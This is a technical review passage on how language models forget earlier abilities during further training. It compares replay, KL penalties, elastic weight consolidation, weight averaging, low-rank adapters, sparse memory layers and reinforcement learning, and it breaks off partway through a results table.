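In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) first trained a toy model of 2 million parameters on four tasks in sequence: adding three-digit numbers, reversing digits, sorting them, and adding modulo 1,000. With ordinary training, the model's accuracy on earlier tasks collapsed as it learned each new one. They then froze a copy of the model before each new task, sampled examples of the earlier tasks from the copy, and trained on these as well. The model kept all its skills without using any stored examples from earlier tasks.

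They also pretrained a 205-million-parameter model on 30 billion tokens of educational web pages and fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematical text. Ordinary fine-tuning taught it the mathematics but made it worse at predicting the web pages. Replay with a KL term caused the least forgetting, and replaying text generated by the model worked as well as replaying real pages. Replay with the ordinary loss caused only slightly more forgetting. This is fairly direct evidence about the pretrained prior, because the loss on the original web pages measures how well the model still predicts what people write.

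Most people use models that have been through post-training, so Marek and colleagues repeated the test on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta whose pretraining data is private. They fine-tuned it on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. To get replay text, they gave the model only the token that marks the start of a document. The output included the title of a clinical trial, an essay on the origins of Cinderella, and some Python code. A KL term on this text almost eliminated the drop in the model's average score on three tests of science and general knowledge.

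A KL term on a public corpus built for a different model, OLMo 3, worked equally well. But training on the same corpus with the ordinary loss caused more forgetting than using no replay. Marek and colleagues suggest that the ordinary loss made the model learn unfamiliar text in addition to Verilog, whereas the KL term only required its predictions on that text to stay the same.

### The capacity limit

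Replay can preserve everything only if the network has room for both the old and new material. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that language models can store 2 to 4 bits per parameter, or 1.5 to 3 megabytes for a model with 6 million parameters. They trained a model of that size on 100 billion tokens, about 17,000 per parameter, and compared it with one trained on only 20 per parameter. They then fine-tuned both on Spanish, with a KL term on self-generated text.

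The lightly trained model got better at Spanish without getting worse at English, but the heavily trained model could improve its Spanish only by losing some English. Adjusting λ changed only how much Spanish it gained and how much English it lost. In a related test with a range of models, strong replay stopped some small or heavily trained ones from reaching a target loss on Spanish, even after 100 passes through the data. With weak replay, every model reached the target but forgot a lot of English.

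Larger models forgot less than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss, but adding replay made more difference than adding parameters. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) also compared using computation for replay with using it for a larger model. A 560-million-parameter model with replay gave results similar to those of a 1-billion-parameter model without it, and needed less computation to run after training. The paper's training curves for a 6-billion-parameter model looked similar.

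The capacity limit matters in practice because developers often train small models, which are cheap to run, on a lot of data, in some cases as many as 60,000 tokens per parameter. Such a model may have little room left for what it learns after release. It is unclear how close the largest models are to their limits, because Marek and colleagues mostly trained models with at most 46 million parameters and inferred spare capacity from model size and pretraining loss without measuring it.

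### Generated text against real text

More surprisingly, Bansal and Sanghavi (2026) found in *Context-Free Synthetic Data Mitigates Forgetting* that replaying text generated by the model reduced forgetting more than replaying its real pretraining data. They used OLMo-1B, a base model whose pretraining corpus is public, and fine-tuned it on 400,000 worked answers to school mathematics problems. Like Marek and colleagues, they generated replay text by starting the model from a blank document, but they trained on it with the ordinary loss. They also tried penalizing the squared change in the weights, without replay.

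| Training | Average on four groups of earlier tests | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5 | 1.6 |
| Fine-tuning alone | 23.6 | 29.5 |
| With real pretraining text, one example per new example | 24.7 | 15.1 |
| With generated text, one example per new example | 27.4 | 26.0 |
| With generated text, one example per two new examples | 28.2 | 29.3 |
| With a penalty on weight changes | 27.3 | 28.4 |

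Their main comparison uses the best of four amounts of generated text but only one amount of real text, which slightly favors the generated text. Generated text still does clearly better when the amounts are equal.

However, about nine-tenths of generated text's overall advantage on the earlier tests comes from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning puzzles on which the model scored 23.2 with generated text and 10.7 with real text. On common-sense questions, the scores were 47.0 and 46.7. The other two groups of tests differed by less than a point, and on one of them, the multiple-choice test MMLU, every version of the model did about as well as guessing. BIG-Bench Hard also requires an exact match to the expected answer, so part of the gap could come from a change in how the model phrased its answers.

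The choice of loss probably explains some of the disagreement with Marek and colleagues, who found real and generated text equally good under a KL term. Suppose that π₀ wrote the replay text and training has only just started, so that π still equals π₀. Writing ∇ for the rate of change with respect to the weights, the average push from the ordinary loss is

Σ π₀(x) ∇ ln π(x) = Σ ∇π(x) = ∇ Σ π(x) = ∇1 = 0

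On average, replaying generated text doesn't change the model until the new task does, and then it pulls the model back toward its earlier predictions. Real text can change the model from the first step, because no model's predictions match web text exactly. Bansal and Sanghavi suspect that web text performed poorly because it is noisy and varied. A KL term removes the initial change even on real text, because its target is the reference model's own predictions.

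That cannot be the whole explanation, because the ordinary loss on real pages also did well in the 205-million-parameter experiment. In that experiment, Marek and colleagues measured how well the model predicted the same kind of text that they replayed, whereas Bansal and Sanghavi tested whether their model could still answer questions. The two studies also weighted the replay differently. Marek and colleagues set λ to 10, which gave the old text far more influence than it would have in a simple mixture.

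In a second experiment by Bansal and Sanghavi, generated replay preserved a reasoning habit that the model had learned in post-training. R1-Distill-Llama-8B is trained to reason at length before answering, and it often writes "Wait" when it goes back to correct itself. On medical questions, it wrote "Wait" an average of 4.9 times per answer before fine-tuning, 2.4 times after ordinary fine-tuning on 32,000 medical problems, and 4.2 times after fine-tuning with replay. The replay text often contained "Wait", even though the model generated it without being asked a question. The model's average medical score rose from 41.6 to 48.1 with ordinary fine-tuning and to 52.5 with replay. Bansal and Sanghavi attribute the larger gain to the surviving self-correction.

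### When replay helps the new task

Developers usually think of replay as a way to preserve old skills. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that it can also help the model learn the new task, which would give developers a reason to use it even if they don't care about preserving the prior. They trained models of 150 million parameters on 4 billion tokens, nearly all generic web text. The target data was only 4 million tokens of either mathematics, code or instruction following. They varied the share of web text mixed in with the target data, and shortened the earlier stage to keep the total amount of training the same.

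They report the results as data efficiency. A gain of 2 means a model trained without replay would need twice as much target data to reach the same target loss. They measured this for ordinary fine-tuning, which restarts the optimiser and the learning rate, and for mid-training, where the target data arrives near the end of a single continuous run.

| Target data | Gain from replay in fine-tuning | Gain from replay in mid-training | Gain from replay plus earlier target data |
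|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 1.87 | 2.06 | 4.80 |
| Mathematics | 1.49 | 1.85 | 2.49 |
| Code | 1.09 | 1.53 | 1.53 |

The figure of 2.06 is therefore the best of three results in one setting. One caption in the paper lists it under mathematics, but the detailed results list it under instruction following. The baseline for the last two columns is the mid-training run without replay, which was already 2.8 to 9.9 times as data-efficient as ordinary fine-tuning. For instruction following, showing the model some of the target data earlier helped more than replay alone. Replay stopped helping with code when three-quarters of the target data had appeared in the first stage.

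Kotha and Liang offer two tentative explanations. The first is that replay softens the change that makes the loss jump at the start of fine-tuning. The second is that replay may prevent overfitting, since the model passes over a small set of examples dozens of times. They illustrate overfitting with a linear regression in 400 dimensions. A model fitted to fewer than 400 new points does worse than random guessing, and mixing in old points brings the error back down.

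These conditions help explain why replaying real pretraining text halved the mathematics score in the OLMo experiment. Kotha and Liang had little target data, and they trained the model on it for the same number of steps with and without replay. Bansal and Sanghavi had 400,000 examples and fixed the total number of steps, so every step on web text replaced one on mathematics.

Kotha and Liang tested their advice at a larger scale by fine-tuning two 8-billion-parameter Llama models using stand-ins for the private data. Replaying general instruction-following conversations improved accuracy on web navigation by up to 4.5%, from a baseline of 32.9%, and helped more than replaying examples from a different web navigation dataset. Replaying web text improved accuracy on a Basque reasoning test by up to 2%.

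### Does replay change where training ends up?

Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim for replay in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*. They argue that replay changes what training converges to, while regularisation only slows convergence. Their theory uses a single-layer transformer in which each weight links one token of a question, such as a surname, to one possible answer, such as a field of study. Training moves these weights towards values set by how often the token and the answer occur together in the current data.

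If the training data contains only new text, the old associations don't influence where the weights settle. Suppose the surname Chen appeared with physics in the old text and appears with law in the new text. If replay makes up 10% of the mix, physics keeps a tenth of the association instead of none, and other words in the question can help determine which answer applies.

The regularisation they analyse is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which adds this penalty to the loss:

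(k/2) Σ ωᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ* is its value before the new training, ωᵢ is an estimate of how much that weight matters for the old data, and k sets the overall strength.

A case with one weight shows how far the claim about regularisation holds. Let the weight's old value be 0 and let the new data favour a value of 1, with a loss of ½a(θ − 1)². Adding the penalty and setting the derivative to zero gives

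θ = a / (a + kω)

If kω equals a, the weight settles halfway between the old and new values, so the penalty changes where it ends up. The weight goes all the way to 1 only if ω is close to zero. Wang and colleagues state a similar condition in their derivation, that old knowledge about a token survives only if every weight attached to it has substantial importance. They argue that a model storing many facts will not meet this condition. Their conclusion therefore applies to importance-weighted penalties that leave some weights almost unconstrained, not to regularisation in general.

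Their experiments do provide strong evidence against EWC. They invented 120,000 people, each with a birthday, birthplace, university, field of study and employer, and taught models about 100,000 of them before teaching them about the other 20,000. Afterwards, without EWC, Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, got the first token of the answer right for 25% of questions about the original people. With EWC it got between 13% and 23% right, depending on the strength of the penalty, and its exact recall of facts about the new people also fell sharply. *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) found that EWC did reduce forgetting, but only by severely impairing new learning.

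Replay did far better. When Wang and colleagues replayed one biography for each of the original people, making up 10% of the training mix, accuracy on those people was 94%. When they replayed two biographies each for half the people and none for the rest, accuracy across everyone was 83%. If accuracy on the replayed half stayed at about 94%, it must have been about 72% on the other half, nearly three times the level without replay. Replay evidently protected many facts outside the replayed sample, which is encouraging for preserving a prior too large to replay in full.

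Generated replay was less effective here, at 63% to 69%. A model's own samples may be a good substitute for web text in general but still omit or garble particular facts about 100,000 people. In a more realistic test, the researchers trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens of legal text. Without replay, the model scored 22% on the non-legal parts of MMLU, which is worse than guessing. Its score was 40% when they used their best method of generating replay data.

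In Bansal and Sanghavi's experiment, a penalty on weight changes beat replay of real text on both the old tests and the new task, so regularisation does not always fail. The penalty treats every weight as equally important, so it leaves none unprotected. However, those runs lasted only two passes through the data, so they do not show whether the penalty would still work in much longer training. Wang and colleagues' argument does not cover KL penalties. In reinforcement learning, the exact solution for a KL penalty depends on the reference model however long training lasts, and a KL term on old documents is itself a form of replay.

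### Where replay stops protecting

All these studies trained models to predict given text. None of them tested replay during reinforcement learning on long tasks with tools, which is probably how a deployed agent would learn. After 300 commands and error messages, the agent's context looks little like a web page, so keeping its predictions on web pages fixed may do little to control its next command, and even less to preserve its values.

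Post-training had taught Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to behave as an assistant in conversation, but its replay text shows that it still wrote like a base model when it started from a blank document. Further training could presumably change its conversation again without much effect on its documents. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, by contrast, the habit of self-correction had spread to text written from a blank start, so replaying that text could help to protect the habit. A developer could also replay old conversations and agent transcripts to preserve some of the behavior that replaying documents alone may miss, but this would protect the post-trained assistant more than the pretrained prior.

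The effect of generated replay also depends on which model writes the text. When a model trains on text it has just generated, the average gradient from that text is zero. If a developer generates fresh text from the current model at every step, the text therefore never pulls the model back, however far it has drifted. Text from a frozen copy does pull it back, but only to its state when the developer made the copy. Marek and colleagues made a new copy before each task in their toy experiment, which protected the skills learned so far but would also have preserved any damage already done. Using the original base model throughout would avoid preserving this damage, but its text could not protect skills learned later because it would not contain them.

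Rare habits are the easiest to lose this way. If a habit appears in one text in a million, a sample of 100,000 texts has about a 90% chance of missing it. Common sampling settings make this worse. Bansal and Sanghavi excluded the least likely tokens at each step, which together held about 5% of the probability, so their samples contained fewer of the unusual continuations found in a broad prior.

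Replaying fresh web text would avoid depending on the model's own samples, but the web increasingly contains AI output, so the ordinary loss would train the model to imitate earlier chatbots as well as people. An archive collected before chatbots became common is cleaner, but its language and coverage of events gradually go out of date. A KL term should be less sensitive to the choice of corpus, because the text supplies only the contexts and the reference model supplies the predictions to preserve.

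## Does restricting weight changes keep the old model intact?

A KL penalty and replay act on a model's outputs, so they directly protect only its behaviour on the text used in training. Weight restrictions apply to the network itself, whatever the input. A soft limit lets every weight change but either penalises large changes or periodically moves the weights back towards their old values. Isolation freezes the old weights completely.

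### Penalties on moving weights

Elastic weight consolidation, which did badly in Wang and colleagues' test on invented biographies, is the best-known soft limit on weight changes. Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced it in 2017. It adds a penalty, (k/2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)², for moving each weight θᵢ away from its old value θᵢ*. The Fisher information Fᵢ measures the weight's importance. It is the squared derivative of the model's log-probability with respect to that weight, averaged over old data. If a small change to a weight barely affects the old predictions, Fᵢ is small and the weight can move with little penalty.

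This penalty is closely related to a KL penalty. When the weights change by small amounts δᵢ, the forward KL from the old model to the new one on the old data is approximately

KL(π₀‖π) ≈ ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ Fᵢⱼ δᵢ δⱼ

Elastic weight consolidation keeps only the terms where i equals j, so it approximates a forward KL penalty on old text. Unlike replay, which needs old text throughout training, it needs that text only once, to estimate the Fisher information.

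The missing terms matter when several weights jointly affect an output. Suppose an output depends on the sum of n weights, and training raises each by δ. The true divergence grows with n²δ², but the penalty grows only with nδ², so the penalty is too small by a factor of n. A language model probably spreads each fact across many weights, which may partly explain the method's poor results on facts.

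Elastic weight consolidation also needs old data, to estimate the Fisher information, so Han, Song and Park (2026) left it out when they compared methods that work without old data in *A Deafening Silence*. They did test a plain penalty on squared weight changes, which needs no data. When they trained a half-billion-parameter model on Korean, that penalty reduced forgetting only by making the model learn less Korean.

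### Averaging new weights with old ones

A developer can also let the weights move freely for a while and then pull them part of the way back. Kleiman, Dziugaite and colleagues (2025), in *Soup to Go*, do this at regular intervals during training by replacing the current weights with

θ ← βθ* + (1 − β)θ

where θ* stands for the old weights and β is usually 0.5. They show that if the averaging happened after every step, it would be equivalent to a plain penalty on squared weight changes. Doing it only occasionally is much cheaper, because the trainer doesn't have to keep the old weights at hand for every update.

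In one experiment, Pythia, a base model with 2.8 billion parameters, was fine-tuned on mathematics and then on law. The table shows its accuracy on school mathematics problems and on CaseHOLD, a legal test, and how far its weights had moved since the mathematics training.

| Training on law | Distance moved | Mathematics | CaseHOLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 38% | 19% |
| No averaging | 91.0 | 0% | 76% |
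| Averaging once, at the end | 45.5 | 4.8% | 74% |
| Averaging every half of the run | 35.4 | 13% | 69% |
| Averaging every quarter | 24.2 | 31% | 67% |
| Averaging every tenth | 10.9 | 36% | 59% |
| Replay, 10% mathematics | 82.2 | 33% | 72% |

Averaging more often preserved more of the model's mathematical ability but lowered the law score somewhat. With replay, the weights moved nearly as far as they did with no protection, yet the model kept most of its mathematical ability. Distance in weight space is therefore a poor guide to changes in behaviour, because some directions affect behaviour much more than others. A limit on distance restricts harmless movement as well as harmful movement.

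Averaging also hindered new learning to varying degrees. In the same experiment on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, averaging every quarter kept the mathematics score at 46%, slightly above its level before the law training. But the score on a test about terms of service stayed at its original 13%, whereas training without averaging raised it to 86%. The old skills measured in these experiments came from an earlier round of fine-tuning, so the results are only indirect evidence about the pretrained prior.

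### How low-rank adapters work

With a low-rank adapter, a layer uses W + BA in place of its frozen weight matrix W. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the adapter has rank 16, A turns the layer's input into 16 numbers and B turns those back into 4,096, which the layer adds to its usual output. The adapter has

2 × 16 × 4,096 = 131,072

trainable numbers. W has 16,777,216, so the adapter is 0.78% of its size.

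The rank limits the number of independent directions in which the adapter can shift the layer's output. It doesn't limit the size of the shift, which is one reason even tiny adapters can change a model's character. It also doesn't limit which inputs the adapter affects, since the layer's output for an input stays the same only if all 16 numbers are zero. As Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, an adapter trained on one subject can therefore change how the model handles every other subject.

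Training a series of low-rank adapters can remove even the limit on directions. Developers often merge a finished adapter into the weights, since W + BA is the same size as W, and they can then train a new adapter on the result. The rank of a sum is at most the sum of the ranks, so 256 merged adapters of rank 16 can in principle produce a change of rank 256 × 16 = 4,096, which is full rank for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. The total change could then be anything that full fine-tuning might have produced.

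It would probably take more than 256 adapters, because adapters don't use their directions evenly and successive adapters may reuse the same ones. Sawada and Goyal (2026), in *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off*, measured this unevenness with the effective rank, exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is the share of the change that lies along direction i. Adapters with a nominal rank of 896 had an effective rank of 361. The shortfall was smaller at low ranks, so a rank-16 adapter comes closer to using its full rank.

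### Whether adapters forget less

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) found that models trained with LoRA adapters scored lower on the new task than fully fine-tuned models but kept more of their earlier abilities. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) also cites evidence that adapters shift the model's token probabilities less during instruction tuning than full fine-tuning does.

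More recent work suggests that much of the adapters' advantage over full fine-tuning in limiting forgetting came from the choice of learning rate. Biderman and colleagues compared each method at the rate that was best for learning. In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) reproduced their result by choosing rates the same way, then tried a range of rates and evaluated the models at several points in training. For every adapter checkpoint, they found a fully fine-tuned one that had learned at least as much and forgotten less, provided that full fine-tuning used the same optimiser as pretraining. This held for GPT-2 on three kinds of task and for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters on mathematics. Higher-rank adapters generally did better than lower-rank ones, the opposite of what one would expect if low rank protected against forgetting.

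Their explanation uses the same kind of quadratic approximation as elastic weight consolidation. Forgetting depends on whether a weight change lies along directions to which the old loss is sensitive. A low-rank change that lies along these directions may therefore cause more forgetting than a full-rank change that mostly avoids them.

Sawada and Goyal found something similar when they trained a half-billion-parameter model on a mixture of mathematics, translation and instructions in Hausa. Three types of very small adapter kept the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text at about 13, but perplexity on the new material stayed between 9.7 and 11.5, so they protected the model mainly by learning little. Standard adapters of the maximum rank lowered perplexity on the new material to 4.8 but raised it on Wikipedia to 19.6. Adding a training reward for spreading these adapters' changes over more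 directions improved both figures, to 4.5 on the new material and 14.7 on Wikipedia.

Adapters may still be useful when a developer can't search over learning rates. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained text classifiers on a series of tasks and found that adapters forgot less than full fine-tuning. But full fine-tuning still ended with higher average accuracy, 64.5% against 59.5%. An adapter with 26,000 trainable parameters forgot about as much as one with 296,000.

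A developer can also penalize changes to the adapter itself. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) found that a plain adapter substantially reduced performance on the original subjects, and that penalizing changes to its more sensitive weights recovered about 4 percentage points. Stronger penalties preserved more of the original performance but slowed learning.

### Sparse memory layers

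Sparse memory fine-tuning restricts which inputs an update can affect. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) pretrained a model with 1.3 billion parameters in which a table of a million slots replaced one of the ordinary layers. Each slot has a key and a value of 1,024 numbers. For each token, the layer does four lookups, each of which finds the 32 keys that best match the current context, and takes a weighted sum of their values.

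Training changes only a few hundred of these values at each step and freezes everything else in the model. Updating every slot that the new text uses would still cause a lot of forgetting, since some slots help with grammar or other general purposes. Lin and colleagues therefore give each slot a score:

score = (share of lookups in the new batch) × ln[(N + 1)/(n + 1)]

Here N is the number of batches in a background sample of ordinary web text (1,000 in this case), and n is the number of those batches that use the slot. A slot that appears in all 1,000 background batches scores zero, however often the new text uses it. A slot that accounts for 0.1% of the new lookups and appears in no background batch scores about 0.007, so it is much more likely to change.

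Updating 500 slots changes 512,000 numbers in one step, nearly four times as many as the rank-16 adapter in the earlier example. But a token that uses none of those slots gets exactly the same output from that layer as before, so the protection comes more from where the changes are than from how few there are.

The researchers taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one at a time and tested it on a separate set of general questions. Its score fell by 89% with full fine-tuning, 71% with adapters and 11% with sparse memory, which learned the new facts at least as well as the other two. Sparse memory still had the best balance between learning and forgetting when they varied the learning rate and other settings for each method, so Liu and colleagues' objection to the early adapter studies applies less here. However, the full fine-tuning and adapter runs used a model without the memory table, and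 the model with the table was better at the general questions from the start.

Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, added memory layers to an existing half-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5. They first trained the new layers on 50,000 ordinary assistant replies, then trained the model to answer medical exam questions.

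| Training | Medical questions | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Trivia questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4% | 13.1 | 25.6% |
| Sparse memory alongside existing layers | 36.9% | 12.7 | 25.2% |
| Sparse memory replacing existing layers | 35.4% | 16.6 | 17.9% |
| Adapter, rank 16 | 39.0% | 15.5 | 19.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8% | 18.9 | 16.3% |

Adding sparse memory alongside the existing layers caused almost no forgetting but produced only about half the adapter's gain. Gupta and colleagues used a single learning rate for each method, so an adapter trained at a lower rate might have done as well. They also note that the preparatory training could account for some of the result. Replacing existing layers with sparse memory caused damage that remained after this training, which is a problem for using the method on a finished model.

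How well sparse memory protects old behavior also depends on the background sample. The model forgot more when Lin and colleagues used the new trivia as that sample instead of web text. Behavior that rarely appears in the sample gets little protection, much like behavior missing from a replay sample. The researchers tested the method on facts, which a system could look up in a document store instead, and left coding and reasoning to future work.

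### Forgetting in the output embeddings

To find out which weight changes cause forgetting, Han and colleagues froze one group of weights at a time during otherwise normal training and measured how much less the model forgot. When they trained on Korean text, much of the forgetting came from the output embeddings of tokens that rarely appeared in that text.

The output embeddings form the model's last weight matrix, which has one row for each token in its vocabulary. The model scores token t by multiplying its row wₜ by h, a vector that summarises the context, and then converts the scores into probabilities. If the correct next token is y, the gradient of the loss for each row is

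(pₜ − 1[t = y]) h

where pₜ is the token's probability and the second term is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. Training pulls the correct token's row towards h and pushes every other row away from it. A token that never occurs in the new text only ever gets pushed away.

These pushes are tiny, but Adam, the usual optimiser, magnifies them. It moves each weight by

η m / (√v + ε)

where η is the learning rate, m is a running average of the gradient, √v is its typical size, and ε is a small constant. If a weight's gradient is 10⁻⁷ at every step, m and √v are both 10⁻⁷. With the standard ε of 10⁻⁸, the weight moves 91% as far as the learning rate allows. With an ε of 10⁻⁴, it moves only 0.1% as far, while a weight with a gradient of 10⁻⁵ still moves 9% as far.

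In five of the settings, freezing the output embeddings with the smallest gradients removed 31% to 51% of the forgetting without reducing how much the model learned. Freezing the matching input embeddings made almost no difference. Han and colleagues then raised ε to 10⁻⁴ for the output embeddings alone. In seven stable settings with models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters, this removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting, again with no clear reduction in learning. An eighth model, the smallest, collapsed at its usual learning rate with or without the change.

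The amount of old vocabulary missing from the new data can therefore help predict forgetting. In Pythia with 410 million parameters, forgetting was 0.04 nats per token after training on mathematics, 0.08 after code and 0.66 after Korean. The amount of missing vocabulary increased in the same order. When the new data was English instructions, the output embeddings accounted for little of the forgetting. Most of the forgetting that the researchers could prevent came from the feed-forward layers, and freezing those layers reduced learning by 4% to 15%.

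The study also suggests that adapters seem safe at least partly because developers usually leave the output embeddings frozen when training them. When Han and colleagues trained the embeddings along with a rank-16 adapter, forgetting rose 23-fold, from 0.12 to 2.82 nats. Low rank did help in another model, where it prevented severe damage at the high learning rates that adapters use.

A coding agent could have this problem, because it might work for months without needing words about grief or gardening. However, these experiments all trained models to predict given text. In reinforcement learning, the update to an absent token changes direction depending on whether the answer scored above or below average, so the updates would partly cancel and the effect may be weaker.

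### Recoverable, but not necessarily close

Frozen weights guarantee that the old model still exists. If a developer keeps an adapter separate, removing it restores the original model exactly. If the developer merges the adapter, they can still recover the original, apart from rounding errors, by subtracting the adapter's update BA, as long as someone has kept a copy of A and B. A full backup of the old weights gives the same guarantee for any kind of training, but adapters need only a small fraction of the storage for each version.

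This guarantee doesn't cover how the combined system behaves while the adapter is in use. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, the model's score fell by 71% even though every original weight was intact. Removing the adapter would have restored the score but erased the 1,000 new facts. Users interact with the combined system, so they benefit little from a pretrained prior that survives only in the frozen weights.

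Repairing a model after training also tends to fail unless all the changes are undone. Han and colleagues tried to repair their models by removing the shared drift from the output embeddings of absent tokens. This recovered less than 5% of what the models had forgotten, and removing all of the drift damaged the new learning. They explain that the same matrix also held changes that compensated for the drift and protected old abilities. Undoing those changes made the forgetting 1.6 to 2.4 times as bad. Someone who discovers after a year that an agent has become harder to understand could go back to the original model, but might not be able to make the agent understandable again while keeping its new skills.

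One way to preserve old behaviour exactly is to use the new weights only for the tasks that need them. A service could load an adapter for database work and switch it off for everything else. Chen and colleagues say this kind of isolation could nearly eliminate forgetting, but it requires a growing collection of modules and reduces transfer between tasks. It also requires a reliable way to recognise each task, which is hard when an agent moves between writing code and explaining it to an upset customer. Isolation also doesn't keep the system close to its earlier behaviour within the database work.

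A separate adapter makes it easier to constrain the model's behaviour. Switching the adapter off recovers the reference model, so a developer can compute a KL penalty without keeping a second full copy in memory. The penalty limits how far the combined system moves from the frozen model.

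## How far do models drift without an explicit anchor?

Some developers now train without a KL penalty, as in the recipes for GLM-5 and Kimi K3. They may lose less protection than it seems, because reinforcement learning tends to keep a model near its starting point even without a penalty. Researchers mostly attribute this to on-policy training, meaning training on the current model's own outputs.

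### Why sampling from the model limits drift

Supervised fine-tuning can pull a model towards any distribution. If a model explains its algebra in sentences but the example answers are bare equations, the loss keeps falling until the model writes bare equations too, however low their initial probability. Even correct examples can cause forgetting. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows in a simple classifier that fitting the style of correct answers can disrupt earlier predictions. The source of the examples also matters. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), training on answers from Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in Gemma-3-12B than in Qwen3-14B, which is more closely related to Qwen3-32B.

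In reinforcement learning, an answer the model never writes can't earn a reward, so training mostly changes how often the model uses approaches it already has.

Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the starting model π₀ is correct with probability p. Let π₀⁺ be the starting model with its wrong answers removed and the rest rescaled to sum to 1. For any model π that gives only correct answers,

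KL(π‖π₀) = KL(π‖π₀⁺) − ln p

The first term on the right is zero only when π equals π₀⁺, so π₀⁺ is the perfect model nearest to the starting model. It lies −ln p nats away, where p is the starting model's success rate. That is 2.3 nats if the starting model succeeds 10% of the time, and 13.8 nats if it succeeds once in a million attempts.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that ordinary reinforcement learning moves toward this nearest solution without an explicit anchor. They treat each update as dropping the wrong answers from the current distribution and then fitting the network to what remains. They prove that repeating these steps leads to the nearest perfect policy the network can represent, provided that each fit is almost exact and the possible policies form a mathematically convenient family. They acknowledge that neural networks generally don't meet the second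 condition.

The first condition also matters, because real training takes small gradient steps. Suppose a toy model has one adjustable score per answer and starts with 7.5% patient correct proofs, 2.5% curt correct proofs and 90% wrong ones. Each step raises a correct answer's score in proportion to its current probability, so the scores of the patient proofs rise faster. When the model reaches 90% accuracy, the ratio of patient to curt proofs has risen from 3 to about 18, and at 99% it is about 57. The optimum under a KL penalty would have kept it at 3. Yet a model that is always right and has a ratio of 57 is only about 0.2 nats further from the start than the nearest model that is always right. Reinforcement learning can therefore stay close to its starting point by this measure and still lose a habit almost completely.

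### The evidence in RL's Razor

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. They also trained OpenVLA, a robot model with 7 billion parameters, to pick up a can in a simulator. Their reinforcement learning used only a pass-or-fail reward, with no KL penalty. For the language tasks they used GRPO, which compares each sampled answer with other answers to the same prompt. For supervised fine-tuning, they used the same prompts with answers from other sources, such as DeepSeek R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry.

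They measured forgetting on six standard tests of common sense, factual knowledge, instruction following and coding, and tested the robot on opening and closing drawers. A model can retain old skills simply because it learned very little, so they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between learning and retention that each method could reach. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task while scores on the old ones barely changed. With supervised fine-tuning, old skills declined as the new task improved, most steeply in mathematics. Using models of 7 and 14 billion parameters for the chemistry task didn't improve the trade-off for supervised fine-tuning.

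The forward KL from the starting model to the trained one, measured on prompts from the new task, predicted forgetting across both methods. A quadratic curve in this KL explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models. A developer could use it to estimate forgetting without testing every old skill.

Language models are too expensive to train hundreds of times, so Shenfeld and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment with a small network. They pretrained it on pictures of handwritten digits and of clothes, then trained it further on the digits alone and checked whether it still recognised the clothes. The digit task was to say whether a number was even or odd, and any digit of the right parity counted as correct. For a picture of a 4, the network could answer 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8, and reinforcement learning rewarded all five answers. One version of supervised fine-tuning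 used 0 as the target for every even number, which trained the network not to give the other four correct answers.

In this setting, forward KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting and reverse KL 93%. The total change in the weights explained only 34%, or 58% when each weight's change was scaled by its importance. Similarly, replay in the Pythia averaging experiment let the weights move a long way with little forgetting.

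The small network also let the researchers change the KL directly. They calculated which correct labels would move the network least and used those for supervised fine-tuning. The resulting network forgot less than one trained with reinforcement learning. Supervised training on the outputs of a network that had been through reinforcement learning also reproduced that network's trade-off. How much a model forgets therefore seems to depend more on where it ends up than on the algorithm used to train it.

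Reinforcement learning also differs from supervised fine-tuning by training the model against wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues tested the two differences separately on the chemistry task and found that the source of the answers is what mattered. A method that trained only on the model's own correct answers, with new ones generated as it learned, behaved like GRPO, while a method that used both good and bad answers from outside sources behaved like supervised fine-tuning.

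### On-policy data or the KL penalty

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Retaining by Doing*, using more models and running reinforcement learning both with and without a KL penalty. They trained Llama and Qwen chat models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge (MMLU) or Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For supervised fine-tuning, they used answers written by Llama-3.3-70B, keeping only the correct ones. For the larger models, the table shows the change on the new task and the average loss on other tasks, in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement.

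| Model and new task | Supervised gain | Supervised loss elsewhere | RL gain | RL loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
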